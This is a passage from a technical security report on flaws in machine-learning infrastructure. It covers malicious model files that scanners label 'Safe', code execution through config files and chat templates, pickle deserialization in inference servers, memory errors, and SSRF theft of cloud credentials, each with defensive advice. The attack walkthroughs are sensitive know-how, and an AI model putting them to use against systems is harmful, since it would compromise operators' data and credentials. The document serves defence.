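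Fixes also take time to reach users. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release in March 2025, but the next two were versions from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

### Scanners and "Safe" labels

Hugging Face runs four scanners on uploaded files: ClamAV, a general antivirus program; Picklescan, which looks for suspicious imports in pickles; and products from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog. A file's final label is the most severe one that any scanner gives. With the site's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six attack files, undisguised, several weeks after the CVEs became public. For comparison, they also uploaded ordinary Keras models, some with harmless Lambda layers.

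| Uploaded file | Harmful | Flagged by | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, function listed as a layer | Yes | Protect AI | Unsafe |
| Keras, safe mode turned off from inside | Yes | Protect AI | None, because JFrog's scan never finished |
| Keras, HDF5 file with Lambda code | Yes | JFrog | Unsafe |
| Skops, chained fetches | Yes | Nobody | Safe |
| Skops, mismatched names | Yes | Nobody | Safe |
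| Pickle with a Skops file name | Yes | Protect AI, JFrog | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer | No | Protect AI, JFrog | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer | No | Nobody | Safe |

The two malicious Skops files got the label "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, which Hugging Face itself had introduced. JFrog's product returned "not a model" and Protect AI's returned "No issue", and the site combined these results into the "Safe" label. Picklescan relied on the file's extension, so it missed the malicious pickle with a `.skops` name but caught the same file when the researchers renamed it `.pt`.

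The scanners also raised false alarms. JFrog's report described a Lambda layer as malicious code even though the layer did nothing. Published totals of suspicious models therefore need careful interpretation. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Other researchers, whom Digregorio and colleagues cite, monitored the site for three months and found 91 malicious models. The two counts cover different periods and used different methods, but the 51,700 flagged models are clearly not all attacks.

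The researchers then surveyed machine-learning practitioners without telling them that the study was about security. The results cover only the 53 of 62 respondents who had loaded or shared models before. They rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running short loading scripts. For Keras, the average was 4.5 with `safe_mode` off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8, and half of those 8 were cybersecurity specialists.

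Some of that increase is reasonable, since safe mode does block one kind of attack. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contact, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field. The drop from 44 to 8 is still troubling given the three flaws in Keras.

The name of a setting may matter as much as what it does. For PyTorch, turning on `weights_only` raised people's comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. With it off, 28 people worried about code execution, compared with 44 for Keras with safe mode off, although a malicious file can run any code in either case. "Safe mode: false" probably sounds more alarming than "weights only: false". Scanners also helped, with 39 of the 53 people saying they would be more comfortable loading a model from a site that has them.

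### Python code shipped with a model

A format that stores only weights needs separate code to build the model. Hugging Face's Transformers library includes this code for common designs. A new design may need calculations that the library doesn't have yet, so its developers put Python files in the repository next to the weights. Transformers runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and they then run with all the user's permissions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 came with such files.

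Siddiq and colleagues counted 36,697 repositories with custom loading code among 2,107,935 on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. They identified these repositories by a tag or by certain file names, so some of the models may load without the code. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other sharing sites. All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub and all 16 on OpenMMLab had custom code. None of the five sites isolates the code when a user runs it.

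The researchers also read roughly 600 online discussions among developers. Many developers thought the setting only allowed loading descriptive data about the model. Others confused it with choosing a particular version.

To look for weaknesses, Siddiq and colleagues first removed files that never run during loading, which left 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. They then ran several automatic analyzers on the rest. These tools search for patterns in code without testing whether anyone can exploit them, and most of the alerts for Hugging Face point to nothing an attacker could use:

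- Bandit, a checker for Python code, produced 74,298 alerts about `assert` statements, 78% of its total. Programmers use these lines to stop a program when something is wrong, such as a tensor with the wrong shape. Python can skip them in some modes, which matters only if a security check depends on one.
- CodeQL, a more thorough analyzer, produced 34,132 alerts about timing attacks, over 98% of its total. In a timing attack, someone guesses a secret by measuring how long a program takes to reject wrong answers. Code that sets up a model on the user's own machine rarely has a secret to compare or an attacker to time it.
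- YARA, which matches files against known signatures, produced 24,778 matches with a file format for 3D drawings, 83% of its total.

Bandit also reported about 10,000 hard-coded passwords. Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit looks for variable names that include words such as "token", which in language-model code usually means a piece of text.

Semgrep, another pattern checker, gave warnings more relevant to the real danger. It flagged 1,691 repositories, mostly for using pickle or other risky ways of loading data, and sometimes for running text as code. But a malicious author doesn't need a flaw in their own code, because they can write the harmful command into it. A flaw in an honest author's code matters when somebody else can feed it bad input, for example by replacing a pickle file that it reads. Siddiq and colleagues describe injection and deserialization vulnerabilities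 as widespread, but pattern matches alone can't support so strong a claim. The count of 36,697 repositories is a better measure of the risk, because a user who trusts any one of them runs its author's code.

### Settings and templates that carry code

For six months, a model repository could make Transformers run code even with `trust_remote_code` off, which should prevent this. A model repository includes a file named `config.json`, which lists settings such as the number of layers. Transformers copied every entry in this file into its own settings, including private ones meant only for internal use. One private setting determined which code to use for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other. If its value was the address of another repository, Transformers would download the Python package there and run it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

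An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-4372 by adding just one line to a model's `config.json`, even if the weights were harmless and in safetensors format. *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, a report by Pluto Security, which found the flaw, demonstrates this with a model that loads normally while the attacker's code reads cloud keys from the victim's machine. The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0 until the fix in 5.3.0, but only if the user had installed the optional `kernels` package.

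Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was unpatched. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time, which is probably a better guide to how many systems were exposed. Both figures include repeated downloads by automated systems, and neither is a count of victims. Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, ten days after Pluto reported the flaw, but the CVE didn't appear until May 24. The new version blocks two private settings by name and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for attention code from outside an official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted settings, because a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers think of every dangerous setting.

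Another example appeared within two weeks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026), an entry from June 3, describes a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue models. The library read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the model's own `config.json`, and this value overrode the user's. A stranger could therefore use the file to allow remote code to run even if the user had disallowed it.

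Text templates can cause the same problem. Many people who run language models on their own servers use GGUF, a format that combines the weights with descriptive data in one file. The data can include a chat template, which arranges messages into the layout used in the model's training. Chat templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with conditions, loops and access to the properties of objects. Unless that access is restricted, a template can move from one object to the next until it reaches Python's functions for running commands, much as the malicious Skops file did.

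SGLang, an open-source inference server, processed these templates without restrictions in the function that sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published the vulnerability as CVE-2026-5760 on April 20, 2026. If an operator loaded a malicious GGUF file, the attacker's code ran only later, when a request reached the sorting function. CERT/CC recommended using Jinja2's restricted mode, which prevents templates from running arbitrary Python code, and noted that SGLang's maintainers had not replied. The maintainers merged the switch to restricted mode on April 29, and according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, version 0.5.11 includes it.

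### Loading a stranger's model

The lender's data scientist can still use a model from Hugging Face if she treats the whole repository as a program by an unknown author. Four precautions follow from these cases.

1. **Use a restricted format.** She should take the safetensors version of the weights if there is one. If there is only a pickle, she can load it with `weights_only=True` in an isolated process and save the result as safetensors. For a model that she only wants to run, ONNX is another option. Her loading script should check the file's contents, since an extension such as `.skops` proves nothing. A scanner may catch some known attacks, but a "Safe" label is no reason to skip the other steps.

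2. **Pin the version.** The owner of a repository can change it at any time, and so can someone who steals the owner's password. She should record the exact revision that she reviewed and a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of every file, including `config.json` and any templates. A signature from the publisher would also show where the files came from. The loading software needs the opposite treatment, because old versions of PyTorch, Keras, Skops, Transformers and SGLang all have known flaws.

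3. **Leave `trust_remote_code` off.** If the model can't work without custom code, a colleague should read that code first. The lender should then keep its own copy and run only that.

4. **Load the model in an isolated process without credentials.** One program downloads the files, and a different one loads them. The second needs to read those files and use a GPU, but it doesn't need cloud keys, the borrower database or an outgoing internet connection. A container can enforce some of these limits. Pluto Security recommends this kind of isolation because it expects more flaws in the "safe" settings. If the loader does run an attacker's code, the code will find little to steal and have no easy way to send it out.

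The model has to stay isolated after it loads. In the SGLang case, the malicious template ran only when a request arrived, after the model was already in service. If the lender tests a model in isolation and then moves it to an inference server that can read the borrower database, similar code would run there with the same access.

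## Unsafe messages and memory errors in inference servers

An inference server can run an attacker's code even if its model file is harmless. Its parts exchange messages, and it accepts text, images and videos from the public. If it unpickles a message, the message can run code, just as a pickled model can. If a part written in C or C++ uses an incorrect number from a request without checking it, it may write data to the wrong place in memory, and an attacker can sometimes use that to take over the machine.

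### How a server divides its work

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers questions about loans and reads photographs of payslips. The chatbot runs an openly available language model on vLLM, a popular open-source inference server. One process accepts web requests and turns text into tokens, the word fragments that the model takes as input. An engine process selects which requests the GPUs handle together, and each GPU has a worker process that does the calculations. Separating these processes lets the server keep accepting requests while the GPUs are busy.

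If a model's weights don't fit on one GPU, the server can give each GPU a part of every layer, which engineers call tensor parallelism. Some operators also split the work of answering between "prefill" machines, which process the prompt, and "decode" machines, which generate the answer one token at a time.

The decode machines then need the prefill machines' results, which are in the KV cache. *Introducing the Valkey Large Object Module* (Subbarao, McGehee and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token at every layer, and uses these vectors to compute attention for later tokens. If a new request starts with the same text as an old one, such as the chatbot's standing instructions, the server can load the saved vectors instead of computing them again. GPU memory is too small to hold every cache, so operators keep many of them in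 a store that all their GPU servers share.

All these processes exchange messages about new requests, finished tokens and cached vectors. Many inference servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, an open-source messaging library. Developers write nearly the same ZeroMQ code to connect two processes on one machine as to connect two machines on a network. They choose where each socket, or connection point, listens. A socket listening on localhost accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, while one listening on all interfaces accepts them from every network the machine is on. ZeroMQ doesn't authenticate senders or encrypt messages unless the developer turns those features on.

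### ShadowMQ

ZeroMQ's Python library includes a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. In 2024 researchers at Oligo, the firm that described ShadowRay, found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, used this function on a socket with no login. An attacker who could reach the socket could send a pickle that named a command, and Python would run it.

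Meta fixed CVE-2024-50050 in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON. The flaw has two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025). The scores probably differ so widely because the scorers made different assumptions about who can reach the socket.

The researchers then found nearly identical code in other inference servers, namely vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, named after the pattern, attributes its spread to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

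Oligo's evidence doesn't show that the flaw in Meta's code was the root cause of the others, although The Hacker News calls it that. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, but the copying it documents starts with vLLM, and it gives no example of a file that vLLM's developers took from Meta. Some teams may have made the mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` is the easiest way to send a Python object and, as Oligo points out, documentation rarely warns about it.

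The developers responded in different ways:

| Program | Response |
|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Left the flaw in its old engine; the newer, default engine doesn't have it |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Kept pickle, but added a check that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
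| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes, according to Oligo |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | Had not fixed this research project when Oligo published |

Oligo lists vLLM's flaw, CVE-2025-30165, as fixed. But according to vLLM's advisory, reproduced in SecAlerts' *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* (2025), the developers "decided not to fix this issue" because the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, the repair would have been invasive, and the flaw affected only models split across several machines. Those are fair reasons, but anyone who had deliberately kept the old engine remained exposed and would not have learned this from Oligo's list. Modular's flaw was also limited to servers using an experimental KV cache option, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*.

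Oligo demonstrated remote code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report any victims. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet by searching for the bytes that every ZeroMQ connection starts with. This search matches any software that uses ZeroMQ, including many kinds that never unpickle anything. Oligo writes that "some" of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers, so the total is a poor estimate of how many of these servers were open to attack.

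### New features with the same flaw

SGLang's developers later added features that repeated the mistake. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how a message broker in SGLang's media-generation module unpickled messages from anyone who could connect. CVE-2026-3060 is the same flaw in a feature that runs the encoder, the part of a model that turns images into vectors, on separate machines. CERT/CC notes that an attack works only if certain features are on and the attacker can reach the ZeroMQ socket.

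zwang86's *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (2026) proposed using a restricted loader that SGLang already had, and the maintainers merged the change on March 27. Its description lists both messaging flaws, but its title names only a third one, in a script that replays saved requests. This leaves it unclear which flaws were fixed, so operators would do well to check that their installed version no longer unpickles messages on these sockets. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes the same flaw, found by July, in a backup system for models spread over many GPUs. The system listened on a network address and unpickled what it received.

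Other inference servers had similar flaws in 2026. The scheduler in KTransformers listened on all network interfaces and unpickled messages without requiring a login, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), published in April. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) reported the same kind of flaw in the scheduler's socket in later versions, so the developers had either missed part of the problem or never fixed it. Replacing ZeroMQ would not solve the problem, because LightLLM made the same mistake without it. Its server for coordinating prefill and decode machines accepted pickles over WebSocket, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026).

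According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, LMDeploy's server checked whether a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it, when any command in it had already run. *CVE-2026-76850* explains that an attacker could use an ordinary web request, with no login, to tell the server which machine to treat as its partner. The server then connected to that machine and read its messages. A firewall rule that blocks incoming connections to the messaging port doesn't stop this outgoing one. Version 0.16.0 switched to JSON, so a hostile partner can no longer send code.

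Traffic from a trusted machine can also be dangerous. AITER, a library for AMD's GPUs, has a message queue that one process writes to and many workers read from. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* describes how an attacker who reaches the writer's endpoint can run code on every remote worker at once.

### LMCache's shared store

LMCache manages saved KV caches for vLLM and similar servers. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server, and the workers send it messages over ZeroMQ. On October 7, 2026, the security firm JFrog disclosed that one type of message contained a pickle. The server unpickled it while reading the message, before checking the message's type, so a single message from an unknown sender could run commands on the server.

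This flaw, CVE-2026-105192, affected every version from 0.3.9, released in October 2025, and had a severity score of 9.8. The score assumes that other machines can reach the server, which by default listens only on localhost. But a shared cache is meant to serve several machines, and The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that LMCache's own Kubernetes example made the server listen on every interface. A team that copied the example would have exposed the port without choosing to. The official containers also ran LMCache as root, the account with full control of a system.

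LMCache had no fix when JFrog disclosed the flaw. Version 0.5.6 resolves it, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a tracker entry from October 16. The developers replaced pickle with MessagePack and a list of permitted data types. They also changed the examples to listen on localhost and stopped running the containers as root. Because the message format changed, operators probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

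This settles JFrog's report, but on October 6 a GitHub user filed six others about LMCache, including claims that strangers could read cached data and that several network services ran commands without requiring a login. The maintainers had not confirmed them as of October 7. One of the six concerned an administrative web server that listened on every network interface by default in version 0.5.5. The developers had already changed that default in test versions of 0.5.6.

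### Writing outside an array

Replacing pickle keeps code out of messages, but a message containing only numbers can still cause harm if the program uses them unchecked. Suppose a C program reserves four memory slots, at addresses 100 to 103, for an applicant's last four payments. The next slot holds the highest risk, in percent, at which the lender approves a loan. To store the payment with index *i*, the program writes to address 100 + *i*.

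| | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Payment 0 | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 | Approval limit |
| Before | 50 | 50 | 45 | 60 | 8 |
| After storing 80 at index 4 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 60 | 80 |

The array's last valid index is 3. If a request makes the program store 80 at index 4, the program writes to address 104, and the lender now approves applicants with a risk of up to 80%. An index of −1 would change address 99, just before the array. Both are out-of-bounds writes, which the program could prevent by checking that each index *i* satisfies 0 ≤ *i* < 4. Python would stop with an error at index 4, but C and C++ generally leave the check to the programmer, partly because it takes time. Inference servers use these languages where speed matters most.

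Most out-of-bounds writes crash the program. But an attacker who can choose what to write, and where, may be able to overwrite an address that determines which code the program runs next. Operating systems make this harder by placing data at random addresses, so an attacker often also needs a flaw that reveals one of these addresses.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, found such errors when they examined three deep-learning frameworks, which are libraries for building and running neural networks. They studied Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, along with the packages that the frameworks' sample applications used. Fifteen of the flaws they found received CVEs. All were in supporting packages, including eleven in OpenCV, a library for reading and processing images.

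One of the OpenCV flaws works much like the payment example. A BMP image can include a palette, a table of its colors with four bytes for each. OpenCV reserved space for 256 colors, or 1,024 bytes, but took the number of colors from the image file without checking that it fit. A file with 300 colors would fill 1,200 bytes and overwrite 176 bytes of memory beyond that space. Xiao and colleagues used a crafted image to get remote control of a machine running a Caffe sample program for classifying images.

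They also pointed out that an out-of-bounds write could replace the model's answer in memory. An attacker could then get a picture misclassified even if the model itself worked correctly, so retraining it would not help. The study supports the claim that frameworks inherit bugs from the packages they depend on. TensorFlow alone relied on 97 Python modules at the time. The study didn't measure how common these flaws were.

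### A video sent to vLLM

CVE-2026-22778, which vLLM's developers disclosed in February 2026, shows that inference servers inherit bugs in the same way. vLLM used OpenCV to read videos, and OpenCV used FFmpeg to decode them. The flaw was in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames.

Video files often store color in less detail than brightness, so the decoder reserves less memory for color. The decoder didn't check that the data would fit, so a crafted file could relabel its channels to make the decoder write brightness data into the smaller space for color.

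The attacker also needed to find out where things were in memory. When someone sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error text, which included the memory address of a Python object. An attacker could therefore send an invalid image to learn this address before sending the video.

The attack worked only if the server offered a model that accepts video, and it required no login in a default installation. Version 0.14.1 included a corrected decoder and removed the addresses from error messages. The lender's chatbot reads photographs but not videos, so this attack would not have worked on it, although its photographs also go through decoders.

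### Prompts sent as numbers

In November 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed a memory error in a specialized feature that lets clients send "prompt embeddings" instead of text. These embeddings are the vectors that a model would normally compute from the text, and they arrive as a saved PyTorch tensor.

PyTorch can store a tensor that is mostly zeros in a sparse form, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. To rebuild the full tensor, PyTorch reserves memory for the stated size and writes each value at its position. If the file gives a size of four and a position of nine, PyTorch writes outside the reserved memory unless the position is checked first. PyTorch has such a check, but it has been off by default since version 2.8.0, and vLLM didn't turn it on.

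CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in vLLM from version 0.10.2, let an attacker with access to the completions interface, which accepts prompts, crash the server or possibly run code. vLLM loaded embeddings with `weights_only=True`, but that setting doesn't check the positions that a tensor lists. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw by turning on PyTorch's check for those positions when loading embeddings.

### llama.cpp's remote workers

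llama.cpp is an inference engine in C and C++ that many people use to run language models on their own computers. It has an optional RPC server, which lets one machine give part of a model's work to another. (RPC stands for remote procedure call, a request for another machine to run a function.) The security firm VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2026-137567, on November 26, 2026.

A client of the RPC server can ask it to copy one tensor to another. The request includes the destination address, and the server is supposed to check that the copy stays inside memory reserved for tensors. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the server skipped this check but still made the copy if the request described the destination as having zero elements. An attacker could therefore give an address before the start of the reserved memory. A different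 command revealed where that memory began, so placing data at random addresses gave little protection.

The attack required a running RPC server on a port that the attacker could reach, so someone who ran llama.cpp on one computer and never started the RPC server was not at risk. The flaw affected builds b11450 to b12657, according to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), and build b12658 fixed it two days before the disclosure. Faisal reports no known attacks as of late November. The project's documentation had already described the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network.

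In an earlier flaw in the RPC server, a value of zero also led the program past its checks. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes how the server skipped all bounds checks if a tensor's buffer field was 0. The developers fixed that in build b8492, well before the new flaw appeared in b11450. The repeated problem suggests they were repairing individual cases and had no single rule for validating every tensor.

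The more commonly used parts of llama.cpp have had memory errors too. One setting in its ordinary web server determines how many tokens to discard when the model's context is full. The server read this number from JSON without checking that it was zero or more, and a negative number could cause an out-of-bounds write. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) gives this vulnerability a severity score of 8.8. In August 2026, researchers at the hacking conference DEF CON presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that these included critical memory errors.

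### What the bug counts measure

In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 3,049 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe, the largest count in AI software. They collected CVE entries and searched the projects' code changes up to January 10, 2023, for words and phrases such as "overflow", "crash", "divide by zero" and "use after free", then reviewed the results by hand.

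The study included only 443 official CVEs, so the researchers identified at least 2,600 of the 3,049 vulnerabilities from code changes. Their search terms covered memory and pointer errors, faulty arithmetic, missing validation, permissions and several other problems. A change that mentions a crash may well fix a security flaw, but it may instead fix a fault that no attacker could trigger. The total depends heavily on how the researchers judged these cases.

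It also depends on how well each project documents its work:

| Project | Vulnerabilities counted | Lines of C, C++ and Python | Per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 2,951,374 | 73 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 1,407,659 | 40 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1,987,920 | 11 |
| Caffe | 70 | 66,678 | 105 |
| Keras | 45 | 194,240 | 23 |

Lai and colleagues found nearly seven times as many vulnerabilities per line of code in TensorFlow as in PyTorch, although the two do much the same job. Some of that difference may be real, but the search probably worked best on TensorFlow, because it was the only one of the five projects to publish its own security advisories and those advisories were used to tune the search terms. A project that recorded its repairs less carefully would look safer than it was.

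The study also ends before vLLM's first release. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) collected 929 bugs from the public repositories of five widely used inference engines and sorted them into six kinds of symptom, such as crashes, and 28 root causes. The paper is about reliability, so most of these bugs may be of no use to an attacker. The sample also includes only bugs that somebody noticed and reported.

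Neither study compares this software with similar software, so neither shows that it is worse. A fair test would apply the same search terms and the same reviewers to databases, web servers or video players of similar size, age and language. Even then, a popular project could have more known flaws because more people had looked for them. The repeated pickle flaws are better grounds for criticism. Python's manual warns plainly about untrusted pickles, yet the developers of several inference servers accepted them over open sockets, and some did so again after a public report about their own project.

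### Keeping bad messages out

The most reliable remedy for ShadowMQ is to stop sending pickles. CERT/CC recommends formats such as JSON and MessagePack, which describe data and don't name functions to call. Developers should also check each message against a fixed list of types and permitted ranges before using it, which would have caught llama.cpp's negative number too. MessagePack alone isn't enough if a developer adds a special type that contains a pickle, as in LMCache.

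NVIDIA's repair authenticates messages with an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver does the same calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. It has to do this before unpickling, or the check is useless, as LMDeploy's was. An HMAC doesn't hide the contents, so messages between machines also need encryption, for example with TLS, the protocol that protects websites. An attacker who takes over one worker also gets its key and, if the messages are still pickles, can run code on the other machines. Authentication therefore works best with a data-only format.

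If all of the processes are on one machine, their sockets should listen only on localhost, but an operator can't always rely on the setting. A vLLM component used a PyTorch service for communication between machines, and operators gave it a private address. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch ignored that address when listening and accepted connections on all interfaces. PyTorch's developers considered this behavior intentional, so vLLM's developers had to work around it. The lender's administrators should check which ports are open on a running server, since the configuration file may not show them.

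Developers can look for memory errors by fuzzing, in which a program automatically feeds another program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for failures. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. Xiao and colleagues found that this works poorly on the model itself, because almost every image goes through the same layers of calculation. Trying one image therefore gives the fuzzer little guidance about what to try next. This kind of fuzzing is better suited to decoders and message readers, where changing a field can cause different code to run. Developers usually combine fuzzing with a tool that stops the program at the first out-of-bounds access, since a small one may otherwise have no visible effect.

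Fuzzing won't find every bug, so it also makes sense to limit what a compromised decoder can do. The lender could decode payslip photographs in an isolated process without credentials, as it would when loading a stranger's model. That process would return only the picture's dimensions and pixels, and the inference server would check that the number of pixels matched the dimensions. This is somewhat slower and uses some extra memory. It also adds another pair of processes that exchange messages, so they should send the pixels as plain data, never as a pickle.

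## Tracking servers and gateways that leak cloud credentials

The lender's experiment-tracking server needs credentials to write model files to cloud storage, and a model gateway needs them to log in to services that sell access to language models. An attacker who can make either program fetch a web address of their choosing may obtain credentials for much of the lender's cloud account.

### The keys in MLflow and LiteLLM

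MLflow is an open-source tracking server with more than 60 million downloads a month, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. It includes a model registry, keeps its records in a database and usually puts model files in object storage, so it needs a database password and a service account that can read and write those files. The security firm Security Arsenal says companies often run MLflow with its default settings and direct access to cloud credentials and internal data.

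A model gateway passes requests from a company's programs to outside language models. Suppose the lender's call center uses a model from OpenAI and its programmers use one from Anthropic. Without a gateway, every program would need its own copy of a provider's key. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, keeps the provider keys in one place and gives each team a "virtual key" that works only on the gateway. When a request arrives, LiteLLM checks the virtual key, charges the team's budget and forwards the prompt with the real key.

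*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM works with more than 100 providers and that the cloud security firm Wiz finds it in about a third of cloud environments. LiteLLM can also connect models to databases, code repositories and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for such connections. Those tools need credentials too. A master key gives its holder administrator rights over the whole gateway.

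### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker couldn't reach directly. An attacker could attempt this through MLflow's webhooks, which automatically send messages to web addresses that users have entered. The lender might use a webhook to start a series of tests whenever a data scientist registers a new model version.

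An attack on the lender's tracking server would go like this:

1. The attacker enters an address for a webhook, and the server accepts it.
2. The server sends a request to that address from inside the lender's network, where the firewall doesn't stop it.
3. The address leads to the cloud's metadata service. On AWS this service is at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the virtual machine itself. Programs use it to look up facts about their machine and to get the credentials of its service account.
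4. The metadata service returns temporary credentials, which usually expire within hours.
5. The server includes this response in its reply to the attacker, who can now use the credentials from another computer.

The metadata service exists so that engineers don't have to store permanent keys on every machine. But its original version answers any simple request from the machine, no matter who caused the machine to send it.

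An attacker with the stolen credentials can do anything the service account is allowed to do. If the tracking server's account can read and write all of the lender's object storage, the attacker can download the model weights and borrowers' incomes, debts and repayment histories. They could also replace the production model with one that approves their friends' loans, or with a pickle file that runs commands when the inference server loads it. If the account can start new machines, the attacker can mine cryptocurrency at the lender's expense. A narrower role would prevent some of these attacks. The credentials' expiry time gives little protection, because copying files may take only minutes and the attacker can repeat the request to get new credentials.

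### MLflow's webhooks

CVE-2026-64849, with a severity score of 9.3, made this attack possible on real MLflow servers. According to MLflow's advisory, reproduced in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-64849*, a default server accepted webhooks from anyone. Its test function sent a webhook immediately and showed the caller the response. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) adds that the flaw doesn't bypass MLflow's login, so strangers could exploit it only where the operator had left the login off.

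The developers had already tried to prevent this attack. Earlier versions of MLflow didn't check webhook addresses, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes. The developers then added a check that looked up the host name and rejected any private network address, but it covered only the address the user had entered. A web server can answer with a redirect, which sends the client to a different address, and MLflow followed redirects without checking their destinations. An attacker could enter the address of their own public server, which would pass the check and then redirect MLflow to the metadata service. DNS rebinding, which also worked against Ray, was another way to bypass the check, because MLflow looked up the host name once for the check and again for the connection.

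An ordinary redirect let the attacker read a response from an internal service. Two less common kinds make the sender repeat its original message at the new address. The attacker couldn't read the reply, but the repeated message might be enough to shut down an internal service that accepts such commands.

One researcher reported the flaw privately on June 12, 2026, and another found it independently and described it in a public GitHub post on June 26. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the formal disclosure to August 2 and the CVE to August 17, and reports attacks within hours of the CVE. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on August 19, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026). Federal agencies had two weeks to patch it, compared with three days for Ray, according to SecurityWeek.

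The evidence of attacks comes from the security firm watchTowr, whose threat specialist Yordan Ganchev told Cyber Daily that its honeypots showed attackers trying to extract credentials from cloud-hosted MLflow systems. That is good evidence of attempts, but honeypots hold no real data, and neither news report names a victim or gives any figures. "Within hours" also understates how much warning there was. The GitHub post had been public for more than seven weeks when the CVE appeared, although a security team that waits for CVEs would probably have missed it.

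### Twelve and a half hours to an attack on LMDeploy

LMDeploy, one of the inference servers with pickle flaws, can also answer questions about images. A request may contain an image's web address instead of the image, and before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy fetched any address it was given, including the metadata service's. GitHub published this flaw, CVE-2026-33626, on its main advisory page on April 21, 2026. The security firm Sysdig soon set up a honeypot running a vulnerable version, and its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory.

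The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes, using the image loader to map a private network. They first asked for the machine's cloud credentials, then tried the usual port of Redis, a database that many inference systems use for temporary storage. Next they had the server contact an outside address they were watching, to see whether it could reach the internet. They read LMDeploy's list of available functions and tried one that disconnects prefill and decode machines from each other. Finally they looked for a MySQL database and other web servers on the same machine.

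The credentials might have been harder to get than the network map. They are text, and an image loader normally fails on text, so the attacker might have got back only an error, which can still show that a port is open. MLflow's test function put credentials at greater risk because it returned the response itself.

Sysdig counts the 12.5 hours from the main advisory, but LMDeploy's developers had published the advisory in their own repository on April 18, about 84 hours before the attack. Sysdig leaves out that earlier date because people can find such notices only by monitoring individual repositories, though a determined attacker could do that. Sysdig set up its honeypot only after the main advisory, so it couldn't have recorded an earlier attack. Even 84 hours is far too short for a company that installs updates once a month to patch in time.

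No public attack code existed at the time. Sysdig argues that the advisory was detailed enough to build an attack from, and that language models make this quicker. That is plausible in general, but nothing in the recorded session shows that this attacker used a language model.

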